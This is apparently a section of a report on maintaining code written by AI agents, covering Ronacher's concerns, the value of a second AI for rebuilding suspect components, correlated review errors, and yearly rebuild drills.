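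In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the open-source programmer Armin Ronacher describes programs that AI agents write, review and repair in continuous loops. He fears that companies will end up with code that people can maintain only with a machine's help. These companies would be in trouble if trade restrictions cut off their access to the best models, if prices rose too far, or if their teams lost the ability to understand their own code.

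He also has a technical reason to worry. In his experience, an LLM that encounters an error tends to add a local safeguard, whereas an engineer would change the design so that the error can't occur. Each safeguard looks sensible, but after many rounds the program is long and hard to follow. If he is right, code from such a loop would take longer to replace by hand than its function suggests, because engineers couldn't easily tell which parts are necessary.

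Ronacher makes an exception for code that does not have to last, such as performance experiments, and for translations from one language to another, which a machine can check. Kernel searches fit this exception fairly well because a kernel has a short reference implementation and new hardware may make it obsolete within two years. A compiler pass or a runtime, by contrast, can stay in use for decades.

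Phoenix (2026), in *Which Code Is Allowed to Be Understood by Nobody*, thinks the need for someone to understand code should depend only on how long the code is expected to last. Someone needs to understand long-lived code, but nobody has to understand throwaway code. However, temporary code often becomes permanent without anybody deciding that it should. This may happen in KernelEvolve, which starts new searches from stored kernels. A kernel may disappear after two years, but parts of it can remain in its successors.

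Anthropic presents the change more favourably. It expects engineers to move from writing code to reviewing it and choosing what to build, and it says Claude's code is now roughly as good as theirs. The earlier move to compilers is a good precedent for this change. On this view, an engineer who cannot write a kernel is no worse off than one who cannot write assembly language.

But programmers could rely on compiler developers, who still understood machine code. The new arrangement is safe in the same way only if some people keep the skills that the rest give up. Guix's experience suggests that this does not happen by itself. The source code of the old GNU tools survived, but people who wanted to build them from scratch still had to rediscover how.

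### Letting another AI do the rebuilding

If engineers distrust one AI, they can use another to write the replacement. This could be an older model from before the suspected problem, a model from another company, or an open-weight model, whose files they can store and run themselves. Using another AI could be much faster than writing the replacement by hand.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. OpenAI's Codex repaired the bugs that Regehr found in Claude's C compiler, and Meta's TritorX covered most of its operators with open-weight models. A company that keeps such a model on its own computers does not have to worry that a vendor will withdraw it.

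Older models may be too weak for harder jobs, as Claude Opus 4.5 was for Carlini's C compiler. A team that discarded everything the suspect AI had produced would also lose useful starting points, such as the earlier rule that Magellan needed to beat LLVM's handwritten speed rule.

It is also hard to know how independent two AIs really are. LLMs learn from much of the same public code, including its mistakes, and some may have learned from one another's output. The effect on error checking can be large:

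chance that both miss a fault = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

Suppose each of two AIs misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both, or 10 in 1,000. If the second AI misses half of the faults that the first missed, the figure rises to 5%, or 50 in 1,000. The second AI still helps, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

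Wheeler's double-compiling method deals with a similar problem for compilers, but two AIs can't be used in the same way. The method works because both paths must end in exactly the same file. Two AIs that write the same kernel will produce different programs, and both can be correct, so the team needs another way to compare them, such as tests or an equivalence proof.

*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects that using one AI to review another only moves the problem up a layer, because someone still has to state exactly what the program should do. The objection is strong for a large program that has grown over the years. Users depend on details that no specification mentions, such as the order of items in a file, and a rewritten version may change them. Even if an AI wrote the old code, people have since reviewed it and used it under real conditions, which they have not yet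 done with the new code.

The objection is much weaker for a matrix multiplication or an adder, because their specifications are short and already exist, and the checking tools do not depend on either AI. A team can reasonably ask a second AI to replace these parts and judge the result by the same tests and proofs as a handwritten one. The second AI could also draft a scheduler or a runtime, but someone would have to spend a lot of time checking it.

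The new AI also belongs in the dependency diagram, because it runs on accelerators through kernels and compilers, some of which may be the suspect components. A faulty kernel could make the model worse at writing that kernel's replacement, and the team might not notice. The team can avoid this by running the model on older hardware with established libraries, if it has set up such a system in advance.

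### Practising a rebuild

A team can find many of these problems early by running a drill. It could choose one AI-written kernel and one compiler rule, block access to the AI, and ask engineers to put working substitutes into a test system. The engineers should start from stored copies of the tools and source code, because if they download everything from the usual servers, they won't discover that an important file is missing from the stored copies.

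The exercise should cover every rebuilding step in order, since writing the kernel may be easier than the other steps. The old compiler might not run on current computers, or the only person who knows how to build it might have left. Builds can also come to require new tools, as GCC came to require a C++ compiler and the GNU C library came to require Python. A yearly rebuild would expose each of these problems soon after it appeared.

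The team should record how long each step took and how fast the substitute ran. Even one drill would give a company better planning figures than the earlier labour estimate, which assumed one to ten days per kernel. The drill would be more informative if the engineers taking part had not set up the AI's original search, because the people who did might be unavailable in a real emergency.
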